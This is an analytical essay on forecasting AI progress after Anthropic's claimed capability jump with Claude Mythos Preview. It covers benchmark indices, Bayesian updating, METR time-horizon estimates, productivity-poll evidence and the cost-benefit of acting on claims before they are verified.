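Ramez Naam argued that the leap in Anthropic's chart was mostly the company catching up. After converting the scores to Epoch's index, he found that Claude models had gone from trailing OpenAI's to narrowly leading them, but that progress across the industry had not accelerated.

The published scores largely support him. Opus 4.6 scored 155.2 in February, when the trend for the best models was about 157. Mythos Preview's estimated score was 161 in April, when the trend was about 159.3. Anthropic gained 5.8 points in two months, 3.5 more than expected from the trend. About half of those extra points closed the gap with rivals, and the rest put Anthropic ahead of the trend. Compared only with Anthropic's earlier models, Mythos Preview looked five to seven months ahead.

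The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt questioned whether Naam's comparison was meaningful. Zvi thought it was, but argued for comparing Mythos Preview with earlier Claude models. If those models scored low because the index undervalued their strengths, Mythos Preview would face the same disadvantage, so overcoming it would be a real change for Anthropic. The break in Anthropic's own trend is useful for forecasting its next model, while Naam's comparison is useful for forecasting the best AI from any company.

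Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI progress, objected that Mythos Preview wasn't artificial general intelligence (AGI) and wasn't even better at biology than the previous model. He thought it was tuned to particular tasks. Zvi replied that Anthropic had never claimed the model was AGI, which makes the first objection irrelevant to whether it was ahead of trend.

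Marcus's point about narrowness is more serious. The model's largest gains were in programming and security. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, it scored 94.5%, almost the same as the 94.3% scored by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But his remark about biology was too sweeping, since Mythos Preview scored 89% on a test of reading figures from biology papers, up from 75% for Opus 4.6.

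### How belief should have moved

Suppose we want to know whether Mythos Preview was at least four months ahead of the trend for the best models from all companies, and how much each piece of evidence should have affected the answer. A reasonable prior for general capability is 7%, the middle of the range for a lead of that size on Epoch's index. Jumps seem to be more common on narrower measures, so the prior is 10% for each of the two security skills. The other numbers are illustrative judgements.

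| Skill | Before the announcement | After the announcement | Early May | Mid-June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit development | 10% | 50% | 29% | 86% |
| Vulnerability discovery | 10% | 33% | 23% | 18% |
| General capability | 7% | 23% | 4% | 4% |

The announcement should have raised belief in all three claims, but by different amounts. For exploit development, suppose Anthropic had a 90% chance of making its claim if the jump was real and a 10% chance if it wasn't, which gives a likelihood ratio of 9. The ratio would be lower if Anthropic had only praised its model, but it also described specific flaws that the software's maintainers had since fixed. For discovery, the chance of making the claim without a real jump should be higher, perhaps 20%, because a large search could turn up thousands of flaws without a jump in skill. That lowers the ratio to 4.5. For general capability, the ratio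 is perhaps 4, since Anthropic could honestly report a break in its own trend even if the industry's trend hadn't changed.

By early May, the tie with GPT-5.5 and the newsletter's low estimate were evidence against a jump in exploit development. This evidence deserved only moderate weight because there were few tests and some were close to saturation. A likelihood ratio of 0.4 lowers the probability from 50% to 29%. For discovery, AISLE's results justify a ratio of about 0.6. The evidence against a general jump was much stronger, because three estimates put the lead at one or two months, and four months was near the top of their ranges. A ratio of 0.15 lowers the probability of a general jump to 4%.

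By June, readers had learned that several of the earlier exploit-development tests used a weaker version of the model and that others had too little room at the top of their scales to show a jump. This undercuts those tests as evidence against a jump, so most of the weight they received in May should be taken back. Their ratio in the table rises from 0.4 to 0.8. The newer tests support a jump with a ratio of about 8, which would be higher if outsiders had run more of them. Because the earlier ratio has changed, the odds have to be recalculated from the even odds after the announcement. They are now 0.8 × 8, or 6.4 to 1, a probability of 86%.

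The surge in reported flaws was perhaps 1.5 times as likely with a jump in discovery as without one, and the curl result was about half as likely. Together they lower the probability of such a jump from 23% to 18%. Little of the new evidence concerned general capability, so the probability of a jump there stays at 4%.

The priors still matter. Someone who gave a jump in exploit development a 2% chance before the announcement, instead of 10%, would be at only 54% in mid-June with the same ratios.

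### Which early readers were right

Anthropic's claim of a leap in exploit development held up well. Its claim about general capability was accurate for its own models but a poor guide to the industry's progress. Its claim about discovery remained uncertain. Naam's reading of the general scores was largely right. *How good is Mythos?* also judged general capability well, but its conclusion that the model was at most slightly ahead in cybersecurity did not hold for the version Anthropic's partners had.

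The writer Scott Alexander argued that the progress in hacking was mostly continuous, and that a badly chosen benchmark can make any steady improvement look sudden. AISI's first simulation supports his warning, since Opus 4.6 had nearly finished it. Epoch's later estimate suggests that exploit development had also sped up beyond the steady trend. Zvi agreed that a smooth improvement can look like a jump, but argued that crossing a threshold may still suddenly change what people can do in practice. The tests of exploit development support that view.

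Several readers tried to predict METR's result. On the day of the announcement, Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, used capability scores to predict about 16 hours. A commenter in the forum discussion *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* noted that the SWE-bench Verified score implied a horizon about 5.7 times Opus 4.6's, which would be around 68 hours. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* assumed the jump in Anthropic's index was accurate and derived 87 hours. METR's estimate of at least 16 hours fits Donahue's prediction best, and the two higher figures are above METR's 95% interval. But METR had tested an early version with tasks that were almost too easy, so it couldn't rule out that the released model did much better.

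The sceptics who said that Anthropic had made up Mythos Preview were wrong, as AISI's tests showed within a week.

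## How a disputed claim should change a forecast

Most readers will be unsure whether a claimed jump in capabilities is real. Someone who thinks the claim is 40% likely to be true still has to decide when to expect the next capability, and neither the developer's forecast nor the old trend line gives the right date.

### Weighting the possibilities

The basic method is to make a forecast for each possibility and weight it by that possibility's probability. If there is a 40% chance that a model is six months ahead of trend and a 60% chance that it is one month ahead, the first forecast gets 40% of the weight and the second gets 60%.

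expected lead = 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 1 = 3 months

The three-month lead is an average of two possibilities, in which the model is either six months ahead or one month ahead. Suppose the old trend would reach some dangerous capability in twelve months. If the lead lasts, the capability has a 40% chance of arriving in six months and a 60% chance of arriving in eleven, for an average of nine. A government that plans to be ready in nine months would then have a 40% chance of being three months late, so the forecast should include both dates and their probabilities as well as the average.

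The spread also shows how later evidence could change the forecast. A conclusive test would have a 40% chance of raising the expected lead by three months and a 60% chance of lowering it by two. These changes average to zero, since 0.4 × 3 equals 0.6 × 2, as they must in any consistent forecast. A forecaster who expects the next test, on average, to bring the date forward should therefore bring it forward now.

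### Whether the jump continues

A forecaster can accept that a jump happened without accepting that progress will stay faster afterwards. Anthropic put Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above the trend line through its earlier leading models on the AECI, its internal index. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, one of Anthropic's slope comparisons showed progress speeding up from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, and the steepest showed it going from 15.7 to 67.4. If the gain was only a one-time jump, later leading models would stay about 5.8 points above the old line. If progress also sped up to 28.8 points a year, that gap would grow by another 13.3 points in the first year.

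| Lead over the old line, in AECI points | At the announcement | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level shift only | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Rate also rises to 28.8 a year | 5.8 | 19.1 | 32.4 |
| Rate also rises to 67.4 a year | 5.8 | 57.5 | 109.2 |

In the last row, Anthropic would be about seven years ahead of its old trend after two years. The rate of 67.4 comes from a line that starts only two months before Mythos Preview, so it is a poor basis for a two-year forecast.

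Suppose a reader in April was 90% sure that Mythos Preview was well above Anthropic's own trend and, if it was, saw a 20% chance that the rate of 28.8 would last. That gives a 72% chance of a level shift only, an 18% chance of a lasting slope change, and a 10% chance of neither. If we count the last case as no lead, the expected lead is 7.6 points after one year and 10 points after two. The slope-change case contributes 45% of the first figure and 58% of the second, so longer forecasts depend more on whether the faster rate continues.

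### The 87-hour extrapolation

The author of *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted Anthropic's steepest ratio into a time horizon. The ratio was 4.28, so the two months between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview counted as 8.6 months of progress. Time horizons had been doubling about every three months. At 4.28 times that pace they would double every 0.7 months, or 2.86 times in two months. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, which gives

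12 hours × 2^2.86 ≈ 87 hours

But the author read the scores off Anthropic's chart and found a gap of about eight points between the two models, which is roughly six months of progress at the old rate. At two doublings in six months, the estimated time horizon is 48 hours. Using the slope ratio instead of the measured gap therefore almost doubled the estimate. Both estimates assume that the time horizon rises in step with the index, as it had for earlier models.

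METR later gave a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours for an early version of the model, which includes the 48-hour figure but not the 87-hour one. This is only moderate evidence against 87 hours, because just five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more.

In a later comment, the author also gives METR's horizons at an 80% success rate, which were 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview and 1 hour 10 minutes for Opus 4.6, a gain of about 1.4 doublings. The author estimates that this horizon doubles every three to four months, which would make the gain equal to four to six months of progress. That estimate fits the measured gap better than the 8.6 months in the title.

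The author then considered what would happen if the new pace continued. A threefold speed-up, roughly the middle of Anthropic's range, would make the time horizon double every month. By the end of 2026, it would reach 11,136 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. The author also entered the one-month doubling time into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts how AI could automate its own development. The result was an AI that could do all AI research by around February 2027, or by around August 2027 with a two-month doubling time.

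The author didn't consider the one-month doubling likely and thought Mythos Preview was probably an outlier. Presenting the scenario with those caveats is sensible, but averaging it with the others would be misleading. Suppose there is a 5% chance of one-month doubling and a 95% chance of three-month doubling, both starting from a horizon of 87 hours. After seven months, the horizon is 11,136 hours in the first case and 438 in the second. The average is 973 hours, and more than half of it comes from the 5% case. For a quantity that doubles repeatedly, the median, here 438 hours, is usually a better single number to report.

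Five monthly doublings would have raised the horizon to about 2,800 hours, or 70 working weeks, by September. Anthropic reports that METR tested Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release that month and thought the model likely couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting multiple weeks. Reliable automation is harder than succeeding half the time, but METR's assessment is still strong evidence against one-month doubling.

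### What later models showed about the trend

Claude Opus 4.7 scored only about one point above the old trend line. This was weak evidence that Mythos Preview hadn't started a faster trend, though some readers took it as a sign of that. Anthropic announced Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview, so Mythos Preview had little time to speed up work on it. Opus 4.7 was probably also a smaller model.

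Claude Mythos 5, released in June, was a better test because it was Anthropic's new best model. It scored 161.3, compared with 158.9 for the best version of Mythos Preview. Anthropic concluded that progress had returned to its old rate, with the trend line "simply shifted up". It reasoned that a compounding acceleration would have taken Mythos 5 further from the old trend. METR also thought its own results were consistent with a roughly on-trend advance.

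Anthropic was right about the direction of this evidence but overstated its strength. The expected gain over the nine weeks between the two announcements was about 2.7 points at the old rate and about 5 at the faster rate of 28.8 points a year. The measured gain was 2.4, but the 95% interval for Mythos 5 alone was eight points wide. If the error in the measured gain had a standard deviation of two points, the result was about 0.44 times as likely under the faster rate as under the old one. Someone who had given a lasting slope change a 20% chance should have lowered that to about 10%.

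In September, Anthropic called the Mythos Preview jump a "one-time event". Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0 and Mythos 5 scored 159.5, a gain of 2.5 points in twelve weeks, which was slightly below the old rate. Mythos 5's score had been 161.3 in June's document, but it changed because Anthropic recalculates every model's score whenever it adds new data. Comparing 162.0 with the June score would wrongly suggest that progress had almost stopped. When it released Claude Opus 5.5 later that month, Anthropic still saw no sustained doubling of its progress due to AI.

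By November, Anthropic had changed its mind. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports that the document published with Claude Mythos 5.2 describes the trend as "better modeled by a change of slope" than by a single jump. Anthropic now estimated that progress was 1.88 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Anthropic's view of the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April | on the old line |
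| Claude Mythos 5 | June | old rate, on a higher line |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September | one-time jump |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November | lasting change of slope |

Unreleased models' scores were an important reason for the change. According to Infobae, METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's document for Claude Haiku 5.5 because METR included new models that Anthropic hadn't released. Forecasters who had only the public models' scores could reasonably have believed all summer that there had been a level shift, though not with great confidence.

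The size of the speedup is still uncertain. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate depending on how it did the analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. At 1.9 times the old rate, a year of progress puts a developer about 11 months ahead of the old trend, compared with about 5 months at 1.4 times. The 1.4 estimate is the better starting point for forecasting the best model from any company.

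METR says the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. It also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case some of the apparent acceleration would be a return to normal.

Outsiders can't resolve much of the dispute themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say exactly how much.

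After METR's report, many forecasters expected powerful AI sooner. thezvi argues that anyone who made a major change must have made a mistake earlier, because people inside the companies had been saying for months that progress was speeding up. But a large change is a sign of an earlier mistake only if the forecaster could have predicted its direction. That is true of people who had ignored those statements, but someone who had weighed them properly and given a 20% chance to an increase in the rate of progress could reasonably move to 70% when an outside evaluator found one in internal data.

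### The fourfold productivity gain

Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, which would also change many forecasts if true. The figure is the average of 130 replies to an informal, voluntary Slack poll. Employees picked from fixed options, and the question included an example of 1.25 times, which may have influenced them. Anthropic later said that quick reactions to such a question were unlikely to be reliable.

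Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* works out what would follow if the figure were right. Redwood takes it to mean that AI helps Anthropic as much as if every technical employee did four hours of work in each hour, including in meetings. Research also requires computing power for experiments, so Redwood uses a rough formula:

research speed = (labour speed)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

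If labour is four times as fast and computing power stays the same, research is about 2.15 times as fast. Redwood attributes two thirds of AI progress to research and one third to bigger training runs, which faster employees wouldn't affect. That gives

overall speed = 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 ≈ 1.77

Redwood rounds this to 1.75, which is close to the doubling that Anthropic's safety policy treats as dramatic. The result depends heavily on the exponent for labour. Values of 0.3 and 0.7, which Redwood considers somewhat plausible, give overall speeds of about 1.3 and 2.1.

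If Redwood came to believe the fourfold figure, its median forecast for an "automated coder", an AI that could take over programming at an AI company, would drop from four years to about 1.3. Most of this change would come from learning that AI was already more advanced than Redwood had thought, and less from faster progress afterwards.

Good evidence that an automated coder is about four years away is equally good evidence against a claimed speed-up that would put it much closer. Redwood considered a true fourfold speed-up very unlikely and guessed about 1.55 times instead. But if a careful survey found a fourfold speed-up, that finding might outweigh the evidence for the longer timeline.

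A claim that would greatly change a forecast if true can justify only a small change when the evidence for it is weak. Suppose a true fourfold speed-up has a prior probability of 5%, and the poll had an 80% chance of giving such a result if the speed-up was real and a 30% chance if it wasn't. The poll then raises the probability that the speed-up is real to 12%. Suppose also that an automated coder has a 50% chance of arriving within 16 months if the speed-up is real and a 15% chance otherwise. The poll then raises the overall probability of an automated coder within 16 months from 17% to only 19%.

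Anthropic's other statements also make Redwood's interpretation doubtful. The company estimated that doubling its overall progress would take a productivity gain of about 40 times, roughly ten times the gain it observed. Under Redwood's formula, a gain of 5.3 times would be enough. Either Anthropic uses a very different model of progress, or its employees meant something else by "productivity".

Employees who say AI makes them four times as productive could easily mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without it. That can be true even if much of the work wouldn't have been worth doing without AI, in which case they aren't four times as useful to the company. Redwood also distinguishes faster employees from more employees, since a company with four times as many people usually gets less done than one whose people work four times as fast.

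Later evidence suggests that such polls overstate the gain. METR suspected that employees had overestimated the effect of Mythos Preview. By October, employees with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, twice the figure for Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Under Redwood's formula, a 12-fold productivity gain would make overall progress almost three times as fast. METR estimated that progress was 1.9 times as fast and attributed about 80% of the increase to AI. Under the same formula, that would require only about a 3.8-fold productivity gain. The comparison is rough because METR's figure covers a whole year and the poll covers only the latest model. METR considered the poll very weak evidence.

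### Acting before the claim is verified

Acting on a claim can be right even when the claim is probably false. Let p be the probability that it is true, C the cost of acting now, and L the extra loss from waiting for verification if it is true. Acting now has the lower expected cost if

p × L > C

Suppose a hospital group hears that a new AI model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Installing security updates faster would cost £200,000 in overtime. If the claim is true and the group waits two months for outside tests, it expects £3 million in extra damage. It should therefore speed up the updates if the probability that the claim is true is above 6.7%.

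In early May 2026, the evidence supported a probability of about 29% that Mythos Preview was a real jump in exploit development. At that probability, waiting had an expected cost of £870,000, more than four times the cost of starting the updates. Starting them would have been the right decision even if the June tests had found no such jump.

L includes only the damage that acting now would prevent. If reliable tests were a week away and waiting would add only £300,000 in damage, the expected cost of waiting would be £87,000, and the hospitals should wait. The estimate of L needs separate evidence. If it comes from the developer, a careless developer may have exaggerated the danger along with the capability. If staff take warnings less seriously after each false alarm, the cost of acting should include any damage that results.

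Acting on the claim does not make it more likely to be true. Hospitals that act on a 29% probability should still say 29% when asked whether the claim is true. Otherwise, other organisations may treat the hospitals' decision as confirmation, even though it was a response to an announcement they have already heard. The decision is new evidence only if the hospitals know something the others don't.

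Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for the automation of AI research, which applies when the company observes or expects a specified acceleration. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 didn't meet it. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports that a day after releasing the model, the company said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Because Anthropic can see unreleased models, this is some evidence that faster progress is coming, but it doesn't show that the pace of progress has already doubled.

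METR had made a similar distinction in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold.

The article on Mythos 5.2 argues that Anthropic should have applied its threshold to that model too, partly because 32 of 100 recalculations of the company's index showed progress at least doubling. The recalculations don't cover every source of error, so this doesn't mean there was a 32% chance that progress had doubled. But a chance of around a third could easily justify extra precautions, even though it would be far too low to justify announcing a doubling.
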